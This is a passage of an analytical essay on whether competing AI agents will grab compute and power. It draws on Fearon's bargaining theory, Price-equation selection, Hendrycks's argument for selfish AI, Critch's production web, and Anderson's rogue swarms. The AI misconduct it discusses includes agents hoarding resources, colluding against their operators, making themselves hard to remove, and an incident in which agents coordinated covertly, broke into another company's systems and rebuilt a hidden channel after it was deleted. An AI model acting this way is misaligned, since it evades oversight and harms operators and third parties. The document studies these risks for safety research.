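Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and on whether defence or attack is cheaper. Suppose one unit of defence offsets two units of attack. If one agent adds 8 units that could be used for attack, its rival needs only 4 to restore its safety. Even if those 4 look threatening, the first agent needs only 2 more, and the exchange soon dies out. If it instead takes two units of defence to offset one unit of attack, the additions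 grow from 8 to 16 to 32 and continue until someone runs out of money. Jervis writes that the dilemma is worst when "the only route to security lies through expansion", because then even contented states must act like aggressors. An agent in that position would act as if it wanted to expand, even though a credible guarantee of its existing share would satisfy it.

The damage a betrayal would do also matters. States that can survive one can wait to see what others do, while those that a single surprise attack could destroy have to act on the first ambiguous sign. Similarly, a software agent that saves its progress every few minutes loses little when another process pushes it off a machine, but one with a deadline in an hour and no saved work could lose its whole task. Frequent backups and flexible deadlines would therefore weaken the motive for hoarding, even if the agents trusted each other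 no more than before.

### Why a deal should exist

Another political scientist, James Fearon (1995), used a simple model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to argue that arguments of this sort were incomplete. They explain why states distrust each other and arm, but fighting harms both sides, so there should be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. For AI agents, "fighting" can stand for anything that harms both, such as killing each other's processes or flooding each other's queues.

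Let two agents, A and B, dispute a resource of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B. A can then expect p − c_A from a fight and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

If two agents have even odds of winning a resource worth 1, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, then a fight is worth 0.4 to each. Both do better with any split that gives each agent between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two losses from fighting. The range exists even if the agents dislike each other and have nothing in common.

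The result assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, that neither agent is risk-seeking, and that the agents can divide the resource as finely as they like. It holds even when the agents are unevenly matched. If A would win 80% of the time, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so B gets much less but still does better than by fighting.

Bargaining still rewards agents for becoming stronger, because a stronger agent gets a better deal. In that example, an agent that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the whole bargaining range 0.1 in its favour, so it has a reason to build strength even if nobody ever fights. Rational agents in Fearon's model have a reason to avoid open conflict but not to stop preparing for it, and those preparations can resemble a Tullock contest in which the prize is a better bargaining position.

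### How bargains fail

If each agent is certain that it would win, each expects 0.9 from a fight and no split can satisfy both. Rational agents with the same information should not disagree about who would win, so Fearon traces the disagreement to each agent's private information about its own strength or determination. Telling each other what they know may not resolve it, because each agent can gain by exaggerating. On a shared cluster, every agent has a reason to label its job urgent, so the others soon learn nothing from the label. An agent with a real emergency may then have to sacrifice something to prove it.

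Rivals may fight over something that is hard to divide, such as a machine that can run only one job at a time. Fearon finds this explanation for conflict less convincing, because rivals can take turns, draw lots or pay each other off. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Software agents could easily do the same, since they have no national pride or rules of succession to prevent it.

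The most serious bargaining failures in Fearon's account are commitment problems, in which both sides can see a good bargain but at least one would have a reason to break it. One cause is an advantage in striking first. Suppose each side loses 0.1 of the value of the disputed resource by fighting, and A wins with probability 0.55 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs a share of at least 0.45 to leave B alone, and B will leave A alone if A's share is no more than 0.55, so any split in that narrow range can hold. If the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, A needs at least 0.55, but B will accept A having no more than 0.45. No peaceful split can hold without outside enforcement once the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined losses from fighting.

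An agent that could change a shared password and lock everyone else out would have a first-strike advantage. Fearon doubted that such advantages are often large enough among states to cause a war by themselves. European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first in July 1914, but they had already been living at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

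A second commitment problem arises when one side is about to become stronger. Suppose that A and B share a stream of compute worth 1 per round, and that each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, which makes the whole stream worth 10 today. They are evenly matched, a fight would cost each of them 1, and the winner would keep the stream for good. Next round, A will receive an upgrade that raises its chance of winning to 80%. Their options look like this:

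- If B fights now, it can expect half of 10 minus the cost of 1, which is 4.
- If B waits, A can give it at most the whole of this round, worth 1. After the upgrade, A will leave B only enough to keep it from fighting, which is 0.1 per round and worth 0.9 today. B gets 1.9.

B therefore fights, and A can also expect only 4. A permanent equal split of the stream would have given each of them 5. A would promise this, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise after the upgrade. As Fearon emphasises, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

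The third problem is that the thing in dispute may itself be a source of strength. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. Compute is similar, since an agent that gives up processing time today will have less to plan, bid or defend itself with tomorrow. A lasting bargain over compute may still be possible. Fearon notes that this problem leads to conflict only if the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in one side's chances of winning, and agents can hand over processor time by the second, which leaves room to adjust. Administrator access to the scheduler is more like a strategic island, because an agent either has it or does not.

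### Meeting again

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce a bargain themselves. Two agents sharing a server, for example, could face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each chooses whether to cooperate by respecting its quota or defect by exceeding it. Suppose an agent receives 5 points if it alone defects, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it alone cooperates. In a single round, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

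Now let them play indefinitely, with later rounds discounted by a factor δ. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Cheating gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperation holds if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

The discount factor, δ, includes the chance that there will be a next round. If an agent has only a 40% chance of meeting the same partner again, cooperation fails however patient the agent is. Many language-model agents run for a single task and then stop, so they have little future of their own to protect by cooperating. They may have reason to protect their operator's future, but only if the operator has built or instructed them to care about it. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ.

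Repeated interaction does not sustain cooperation when a single betrayal can eliminate the other side. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to live in peace but would rather shoot the other in the back. The victim cannot retaliate, so threatening retaliation is useless. An agent that can permanently delete a rival's files and credentials is in the same situation, but one that can only delay a rival's jobs will have to deal with that rival again.

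### What is different about AI agents

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players already know everything about the game, so more information would not help them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that a conditional commitment would help, because if one player binds itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate. Unlike a state or a gunslinger, a software agent might be able to make that commitment by letting others read its code.

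Tennenholtz formalised the idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Players submit programs, each program receives the other's code as input, and the programs then choose the moves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each player gets 3, while a player that switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round without outside enforcement. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

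This has been harder to do in practice. A rule that requires identical text fails if one programmer adds a comment. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing an opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have since made the analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that parsed their opponents' code and adapted their strategies to it. But such a program commits an agent only if the agent cannot override it. The rest of a language-model agent's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which nobody can yet read well enough to verify a commitment.

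Copies of one model may find it easier to predict each other, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that this could help them coordinate. But because they are alike, they can also all seek the same resource at once. Traders who follow similar signals sell together and deepen a crash. Similarly, if a thousand copies each work out that midnight is the cheapest time to run a job, they will fill the servers at midnight. Copies that serve different users also remain rivals, even if they predict each other well.

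Fast changes in ability make agreement harder. States usually grow stronger over years, which gives others time to renegotiate. An operator can replace an agent's model overnight or start a hundred more copies of it, so other agents that know about the change in advance may have reason to act before it happens. Fearon's remedy for states was for the rising side to limit or share its new strength. Operators could do something similar by tying an agent's compute quota to its account rather than its ability to compete, so that an upgrade brings no extra compute.

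Weak identity is a more ordinary problem, and perhaps a larger one. The threshold of 0.5 assumed permanent punishment. If punishment lasts only one round, an agent that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2δ later, so it comes out ahead at any discount factor below 1. An agent that can open a new account and receive a newcomer's trust avoids even that loss. Agents could instead post a deposit worth more than the 2 they would gain, and forfeit it if caught cheating. This would restore the deterrent without others having to track their identities.

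Greater intelligence alone does not solve these problems. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats bargaining as a separate skill and lists incompatible commitments and different ideas of fairness among the ways capable agents can fail at it. Many deals are possible in the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but if each agent insists on 0.6 for itself, they will fight over a resource that both wanted to share. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) found this difficulty among learning agents whose policies followed different norms and could not adapt. Agents that could adapt did better but were easier to exploit. In a 2026 benchmark described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, stronger reasoners defected more readily in one-shot games, as one would expect from players that understand the Prisoner's Dilemma.

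Contracts can avoid some of this conflict. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which self-interested language-model agents bargain and write their own agreements. Its premise is that splitting one resource is zero-sum, while bargaining over several can benefit everyone. For example, an agent short of memory could trade its spare processor time for another agent's spare memory. Such a contract still has to be enforced, and a reliable means of commitment can also make threats more credible. An agent could use it to commit to crashing a shared server unless the others pay.

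### Owners, rules and coalitions

Much of this theory describes rivals with no authority above them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that commitment problems are the greater danger. No one can enforce a deal between those states. An agent on a company's cluster, by contrast, has an operator who owns the machines, sees at least some of the logs and can suspend its account.

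The operator can start by settling who owns what. Corchón contrasts contests with the rest of economics, where people hold clear property rights and trade. If each agent has a fixed quota that it can use or sell, agents have no prize to compete for, and one that needs more has to buy it. Jervis similarly argues that states would lose one motive for seizing foreign resources if an international authority could guarantee access to them. But if the operator sets next month's quotas according to this month's use, agents have a reason to compete for larger quotas by wasting compute to look busy.

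Penalties can deter defection even in a single encounter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting never gains more than 2, so a penalty of 5 deters it if the operator catches more than 40% of offenders. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose building such incentives into a "governance graph" that sets out who may act, what monitors can observe and which actions are penalized. They want compliance to be each agent's best response, whatever goals it may have picked up in training. That works only if the penalty sets back the agent's goals. Suspension would deter an agent that plans ahead to finish a task, but with one that over-reserves compute out of habit, it would only free the compute.

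Rivals can restrain an agent too. Wu argues that rival systems could often block one system's bid for dominance, because building enough strength to resist usually takes less time than building enough to dominate. An AI system might even protect humans from a competitor if the competitor would gain more from their destruction than it would. Wu gives no model for this and assumes what Jervis would call an advantage for defence. If one successful intrusion gives an attacker control of a rival's accounts, the rival may have no time to catch up.

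A further objection to relying on rivals is that everything that helps agents reach a bargain with each other also helps them reach one at someone else's expense. A bargain within Fearon's range leaves both fighters better off, but not necessarily a third party. If two agents stop spending 0.1 each on sabotage, they can use the 0.2 they save to get more compute from the humans who supply it. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents which behave well in isolation can drift into collusion when they interact, as pricing agents have done, and that audits of single agents would not detect it.

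A coalition has bargaining problems of its own, however, because each member would prefer that the others do the work and take the risks. In Corchón's account of contests between groups, the effect of size depends on the prize. If every member benefits in full, as from the removal of a usage limit, and each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, the larger group makes more effort in total, although each member does less. If the members have to divide the prize, as they would with processor time, and additional effort does not get harder too quickly, the smaller group makes more effort in total. A large coalition of agents would therefore be better suited to weakening a rule that constrains all of them than to seizing compute for its members to share.

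A coalition of agents would also have to divide any gains without an outside authority, which brings back the commitment problems. An operator could exploit this weakness by offering extra quota to the first member that reports the plan, much as competition authorities grant leniency to cartel members. This should work best on agents with different goals. Copies that share a goal would have little reason to inform on each other or to shirk, so restraining them requires limits that hold even if they cooperate perfectly, such as fixed quotas and credentials that expire.

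## The argument from natural selection

Selection could fill a cluster with acquisitive agents even if they were much simpler than the rational ones in Fearon's model. Anyone who expects this has to show that the versions that take more compute are the ones that multiply, and that they do so fast enough to matter.

### Three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance), and some variants must persist longer or multiply faster than others (differences in fitness). Darwin published his theory decades before anyone knew DNA's role in inheritance. None of the three conditions requires genes, so the same logic can apply to ideas, companies or software.

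For AI agents, the population could consist of several different things:

| Population | How its members vary | What later members inherit | What makes some spread further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Size, training data, safety training | Weights, data and methods that the developer reuses | Sales, downloads, the developer's choice of what to build on |
| Prompts and settings | Wording, tools, permissions | The text itself, copied word for word | Users keep and share what works |
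| Running copies | Task, memory, saved notes | The same weights, plus any notes passed on | Operators start some copies and stop others |
| Products | Price, features, default limits | Designs kept for the next release or imitated by rivals | Customers and investors |

Prompts fit the conditions for natural selection best, because people copy them exactly, change a line and keep whichever version does better. Even when developers train a new model version from scratch, they usually reuse much of the old data, design and training tasks, and inheritance requires only that the new version resemble the old one. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions vary little, so selection among them has little effect. It can have more effect if each copy keeps notes on what worked and the operator gives the best performer's notes to every new copy.

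Products can also inherit from their rivals. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers that were faster and more secure, and its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Competition between browsers produced tabs and pop-up blockers because the people choosing a browser wanted them. When Lewontin's conditions hold, traits that help a variant spread become more common, but the conditions do not determine which traits those are.

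### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates selection from every other cause of change in a population. One common form is

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Let z be the amount of compute an agent reserves for each job. The agent's fitness, w, is the number of agents it contributes to the next round, counting itself if it stays in service, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz̄ is the change in the average reservation from one round to the next, while Δz is the difference between an agent's reservation and that of its successors. E is the average over all agents in the first round.

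The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive when agents that reserve more tend to leave more successors. The last term measures change in transmission, which is any change in the trait between an agent and its successors, such as when a developer retrains the copies or introduces a bug.

Consider ten agents, five of which reserve 4 units per job and five of which reserve 6, for an average of 5. The operator retires one of the 4-unit agents and makes an extra copy of a 6-unit agent. The 4-unit agents have then left 0.8 successors each on average, and the 6-unit agents 1.2. Average fitness is 1, so

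Cov(w, z) = (0.8 × 4 + 1.2 × 6)/2 − 1 × 5 = 0.2,

and the average reservation rises to 5.2 units. But if the operator also cuts every agent's reservation by 0.3 units before the next round, the transmission term is −0.3 and the average falls to 4.9, even though selection still favoured the larger reservations. Selection also weakens as the 4-unit agents disappear. Once all the agents are alike, the covariance is zero.

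A positive covariance doesn't mean compute caused the success. If the 6-unit agents came from a developer who also wrote better instructions for handling complaints, the operator might copy those agents for their instructions and get the larger reservations as well. An acquisitive trait can spread this way without helping the agents that have it.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose one version of a customer-service agent uses 50% more compute than the others and closes 10% more cases. An operator who ranks agents by cases closed will copy it. An operator who ranks them by cases closed per unit of compute will drop it, because it closes only 73% as many per unit as the others (1.1/1.5). Scarcity raises the price of compute, which gives operators who pay for it more reason to use the second ranking. Competition for compute could therefore select for agents that use less of it. The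 acquisitive version does better where someone else bears the cost, as on a shared cluster that charges nothing for long reservations.

The Price equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any population. It shows what to measure to find out whether acquisitive agents are spreading, but it can't show in advance that they will.

### How large the advantage has to be

Even if compute does bring an agent more copies, a small advantage takes a long time to change a population. Let a variant begin with a share p₀ of all compute. If its compute multiplies by a each month while everyone else's multiplies by b, its share p after t months satisfies

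p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × (a/b)^t.

The table shows the share of a variant that starts with 1% while the rest grow by 10% a month.

| Variant's monthly growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 8% | 69% |
| 15% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 12% growth, the acquisitive variant needs a little over 21 years to reach half of all compute. At 30%, it needs 28 months. A variant with a slight tendency to reserve more compute than it needs could exist for a decade without changing the population much, while one with a large advantage could transform the population between two budget cycles. Whether acquisitive variants are a concern therefore depends on the size of their advantage.

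These growth rates are unrealistic over long periods. Compute that grew by 10% a month for 25 years would increase about 2.6 trillion times. But the shares depend only on the ratio a/b, so the first row would be the same if total compute never grew and the variant gained about 1.8% on the rest each month.

The monthly interval is also arbitrary. The 25 years in the first row represent 300 rounds of copying, which an operator who adjusted a fleet of agents daily would complete in ten months. Operators can change prompts and settings that quickly, although new model versions take longer. A steady advantage over hundreds of rounds is still a strong assumption, because rivals can imitate the successful variant and operators can change what they reward.

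### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gave the argument its fullest form in 2023. It has roughly seven steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. Newer agents will resemble older ones.
3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Competition will be intense enough that selection, more than developers' intentions, decides what the most influential agents are like.
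5. Selfish agents will spread faster than agents that put human interests first.
6. Most of the mechanisms that support cooperation in nature will not protect humans from them.
7. Selfish agents that are more intelligent than humans could take control away from them.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects many agents because a bank, an army and a household want different things from AI, and because a group of varied systems usually makes better decisions than any one of them. He considers it highly improbable that everyone would instead use one trustworthy laboratory's system, which would leave no variants to select among.

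#### Firms and armies as the environment

In the fourth step, organisations under pressure from rivals do most of the selecting. Hendrycks describes a firm whose AI has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed instructions. The firm finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign. Later it gives the system access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and authority to hire and fire. People check the system's work closely at first, but stop after months without having to correct it. Firms that refuse to delegate lose ground to firms that do. Armies face similar pressure if waiting for human approval makes them slower than the enemy.

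In this story, the advertising system gains a great deal of power without having to seek it. People give it access because they expect that to be useful, and all of the access falls within its assigned task. A monitor looking for theft or broken quotas would find nothing, which makes this version of the argument harder to dismiss than the one about a chess robot that robs banks.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already overrides caution. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched for moves using rules that its programmers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its programmers had no written strategy to inspect. Language models later acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each stage, developers gave up some ability to inspect and control their systems in return for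 better performance.

This history shows that developers will give up a safety property when keeping it is too great a disadvantage. AlphaZero was no more selfish than Deep Blue, so this isn't an example of developers giving up unselfishness. But selfish traits are harder to notice and remove in opaque systems, which weakens the transmission term in Price's equation as a defence.

#### Why selfish variants are supposed to win

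Hendrycks uses "selfish behaviour" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information to propagate, often to others' detriment. Such behaviour requires no motive. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. He also says an AI system often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves a person without a job.

A definition that broad makes the fifth step easy to satisfy, because any product that customers prefer will spread at the expense of its competitors and perhaps of some workers. To show that the outcome is dangerous, Hendrycks needs the narrower claim that deceptive or power-seeking agents spread faster than honest and restrained ones. He gives several reasons for believing it.

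An agent with weaker constraints has more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything open to an agent told never to break it, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. How much this helps depends on how others respond. If a violation earns a firm 10 and inspectors catch one violation in twenty, the fine has to exceed 200 for lawbreaking to lose money on average. If the fine is lower, firms with unscrupulous agents will tend to grow faster than the rest, while a higher fine gives law-abiding firms the advantage.

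Operators are more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to remove than one that daily operations have come to depend on, so over time the agents still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove. Old payroll software survives for the same reason. This can happen even if the agents did nothing to bring it about. It favours agents that are embedded in an organisation, which is different from favouring agents that want to survive. However, an agent that deliberately made itself indispensable would also be more likely to stay in use.

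Users also adopt agents that appear useful, whether or not they perform well. If users can't check an answer, more of them may choose an agent that tells them what they expect to hear than one that is right. Hendrycks adds that an agent with more influence and resources will do better at its creator's goals, so people will adopt it more widely. This last reason links selection to the value of compute, but the earlier limit still applies, because an agent whose task needs 4 units of compute will do no better with 9.

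#### What might protect humans

Hendrycks then examines whether cooperation could evolve anyway. Reciprocity helps only while both sides have something to offer, and he expects humans will eventually have little that highly capable agents need. Agents might continue to reciprocate among themselves. Kin selection, in which animals help relatives that share their genes, would not lead agents to help humans either, because helping a human would not propagate an agent's code.

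Group selection is more complicated, as the earlier database server example shows. A burst of queries gave its sender 3 and took 1 from each of the ten agents, including the sender, so if k agents send bursts, each of them gets 3 − k and each of the others gets −k. Senders always get 3 more than the others, however badly the server performs. An operator who copies the best performers will therefore spread the habit until all ten agents send bursts and each gets −7, although none of them has worked out that sending bursts benefits the sender.

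The same payoffs can select for overuse when the operator compares individual agents and for restraint when the operator compares whole teams. Suppose two servers have ten agents each, and two agents send bursts on the first server while eight do so on the second. Average payoffs are −1.4 and −5.6, respectively. If the operator copies the two best of the twenty agents, both will be senders from the first server. If the operator copies the better team, eight in every ten agents will hold back.

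Hendrycks replies that successful groups might consist entirely of AI agents. A team whose members share a server considerately could still treat humans as outsiders, just as human groups have often favoured their own. Choosing between teams would then stop agents from overloading the server but would not keep them under human control. He has more hope for incentives, agents that internalise norms, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters.

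Natural selection will act on AI agents in some form, because Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Whether it makes them dangerous depends on the fourth and fifth steps of the argument. For those steps, Hendrycks offers a plausible story and some analogies but does not estimate how large a selfish variant's advantage would be. The size matters because 69% in 25 years would be a long-term concern, while 80% in three years would be an emergency. There is a separate dispute about how well the biological comparison fits systems that people design.

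### When compute breeds capability

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given a shorter version of the argument in public talks. He argues that if superintelligent systems compete for data centres, the one that controls the most can learn the most, become more capable and acquire still more. A system with a slightly stronger tendency to grab resources would then displace the others. Hinton has also said there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

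Hinton's version adds feedback, because a variant's advantage grows as it gets larger. Between rivals of equal size, a small difference in acquisitiveness could then settle the contest much sooner than in the table. But feedback also protects whichever variant is already ahead. Suppose every variant grows by 10% a month, plus 0.2 percentage points for each 1% of all compute that it holds. A variant with 99% of the compute grows by 29.8% a month. A newcomer with 1% grows by only 12.2%, even if being better at acquiring resources adds 2 points to its growth, so its share shrinks. With feedback that strong, the winner is likely to be the system that got large first, whether by acquiring resources aggressively or because its developer had the most money.

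The feedback also requires that systems can obtain data centres themselves or persuade people to hand them over. Where owners allocate the servers, an acquisitive system gains nothing unless its acquisitiveness makes the owners favour it. Hinton is describing a later stage than Hendrycks, in which the systems themselves compete and are no longer just products that firms choose between.

### Competition between automated firms

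Selection among firms might lead to expansion even if no AI agent had a selfish trait. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, explored this possibility in a forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that would continue much as before if someone replaced the agents taking part.

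In the best-known of Critch's stories, companies buy software that recommends management decisions, then let it manage staff directly. Companies with automated management grow faster. They begin to trade mostly with one another, because automated suppliers and customers respond more quickly, and form what he calls a production web. Its activities become too complex for people to follow. Shareholders and directors see rising profits and have little reason to intervene. Eventually the web uses up or pollutes resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

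Each system in the story may be doing a job somebody assigned it. The network of firms still expands, because firms that hesitate lose business to those that don't. Testing each system for power-seeking would therefore miss the problem, and replacing a reckless automated manager with a careful one would only send customers to other firms.

The owners in Critch's story have a reason to object, since shareholders need drinking water too, and a management system that served their interests well would tell them what was happening. But one firm that stopped would not save the water supply, so its owners would need an agreement that bound the other firms. This is the tragedy of the commons with companies in place of agents. A government able to tax water use or suspend a company's licence could change which firms grow, so the story is most convincing where governments are weak, depend on the same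 firms, or compete with one another for the revenue.

### Selection at a frontier

Hanson (1998) presents the purest model of selection for expansion in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which describes a wave of colonisation spreading from star to star. Colonists land at an "oasis", build up its resources for a while, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson asks which colonists we should expect to find at the leading edge after a very long time, regardless of what the first colonists wanted.

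A colony that launches N seeds, of which one in A survives the journey, founds N/A new colonies on average. Let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time between generations. Hanson argues that colonists at the leading edge will have the strategy that achieves the

greatest x/T for which N/A ≥ 1.

Colonists at the leading edge travel as fast as they can without dying out. If each colony founded more than one new colony on average, some colonists could launch a little sooner or fly a little further, lose more seeds on the way, and still replace themselves. They would then become the new leading edge. This continues until a colony able to launch a million seeds sends them on flights so risky that, on average, only one survives to found another colony.

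The result depends on assumptions that Hanson states openly. Colonists' values must vary or be able to change, and colonies must be free to act on them. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. The process must also run long enough for selection to outweigh the plans of the first colonists.

A data centre differs from Hanson's frontier because it has an owner who can refuse entry. Software spreading across poorly defended computers on the internet comes closer, because the first program to break into a machine may get it. Hanson himself suggested that his analysis might extend to "agents colonizing more abstract spaces", such as companies exploring possible designs.

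In Hanson's model of space colonization, selection for speed leaves very few colonists far behind the frontier, and those few are hurrying to catch up. The wave can leave large quiet regions with vast unused resources, rather than a universe full of wealthy colonists. Similar pressure on AI agents might produce programs that copy themselves to the next machine as soon as they can and make little use of the one they are on. These programs would be extremely expansion-oriented, but each would hold very little power.

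Selection at a frontier also doesn't determine what the colonists ultimately want. A patient civilisation that hopes to fill its worlds with happy people could expand at nearly full speed now and wait to create those people until others can no longer take its worlds. During the race, it would behave much like a civilisation that aims only to spread, and the difference might only appear afterwards.

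Scientists have also used selection to reach the opposite conclusion. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that limits to growth would leave only civilisations that had given up material expansion. Carl Sagan and William Newman similarly thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could colonise much of the galaxy. These arguments are as Darwinian as Hanson's, but they assume that expansion kills a civilisation, while he assumes that it keeps one ahead. For AI agents, the equivalent disagreement is over whether seizing compute leads to more copies of an agent or to the suspension of its account.

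### Groups with larger ambitions

Selection might also act on groups that agents form among themselves. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) argues that "rogue swarms", groups of agents that coordinate without permission, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. Ambitious goals are those that take a lot of compute, intelligence or access to achieve. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The argument has three parts: formation, drift and selection.

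Formation concerns which agents seek help. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit or coerce others. As agents become more capable, those with modest goals will need help less often, so the agents still seeking it will increasingly be the ambitious ones.

Suppose there are 100 agents with modest goals and 5 with ambitious ones, and that 50 of the modest agents and all 5 ambitious agents get stuck and look for partners. Ambitious agents then make up 9% of those looking. After an upgrade, only 1 modest agent and 4 ambitious agents get stuck, so the ambitious share rises to 80%. The typical group is now far more ambitious, but the number of ambitious agents seeking help has fallen from 5 to 4, and the pool of stuck agents has shrunk from 55 to 5. Formation thus predicts a change in what rogue groups want, but not an increase in their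 number. Each group may still be more capable and therefore more dangerous.

Drift concerns goals that change after a group has formed. If members occasionally pick up new goals, a member with a more ambitious goal will want more influence and so will try harder to spread that goal. Anderson's drift is a kind of selection, with goals as the variants and the group as their environment, whereas drift in biology is random change. Anderson calls this part of the argument more speculative and notes that nobody knows whether each attempt to spread a goal is more likely to succeed when the goal is ambitious. If agents promoted an ambitious goal three times as often as other goals, but each attempt was only a third as likely to succeed, the ambitious goal would have no advantage.

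The last part of the argument, selection, concerns which groups survive disruption. Monitoring, or even routine deletion of files, will break up some groups and leave the more covert and persistent ones. Records of their behaviour might also enter the training data of later models, which could then inherit the tendency to form groups. Anderson doesn't expect a single incident to have much effect through training data, but thinks repeated incidents could.

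Anderson credits the core of this reasoning to a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. This is probably *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect takeover risk*, a post from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. The newsletter *Against Moloch 38* lists the post under that title and describes it as drawing lessons about unsanctioned coordination from recent incidents.

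So far there has been one large case to check the argument against. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, as formation would predict. OpenAI cleared the first message board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set up another.

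The group persisted, rebuilding its means of communication after losing them, but its goal did not become more ambitious. Anderson acknowledges that it "stayed focused on the unambitious goal" of getting the answers to the test. This counts against the argument's step from persistence to ambition, although one case can't rule out a tendency, and the group may not have lasted long enough for its goals to change.

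## How far the evolutionary analogy holds

Dogs vary, resemble their parents and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Most breeds, including the cocker spaniel, are nevertheless gentle with people, because people choose which dogs have puppies. Hendrycks instead illustrated selfish behaviour with wild animals such as the cuckoo. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI systems have so far evolved in the way dogs did, and that competition between companies is not a good reason to expect AI systems to be selfish.

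### Domesticated and feral

They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He treats Lewontin's conditions as a minimum and places populations along several dimensions, from marginal cases of natural selection to textbook ones. In a textbook case, copying is accurate but not perfect, and offspring inherit only from their parents. Small inherited changes make small differences to fitness, so a population can improve step by step. An individual's success depends more on its own traits than on luck, and specialised cells such as eggs and sperm handle reproduction.

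AI development differs from textbook evolution. Digital copying introduces very few errors, so most variation comes from engineers, who can replace a whole design at once. Companies also borrow from their rivals, so one system can descend from several lineages. But Boudry and Friederich give most weight to whether an intelligent agent directs the process, and above all whether one chooses the survivors.

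Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also meets, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks had dismissed the distinction between breeding and blind selection as having little theoretical importance. His critics agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions are met, but they think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

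A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too.

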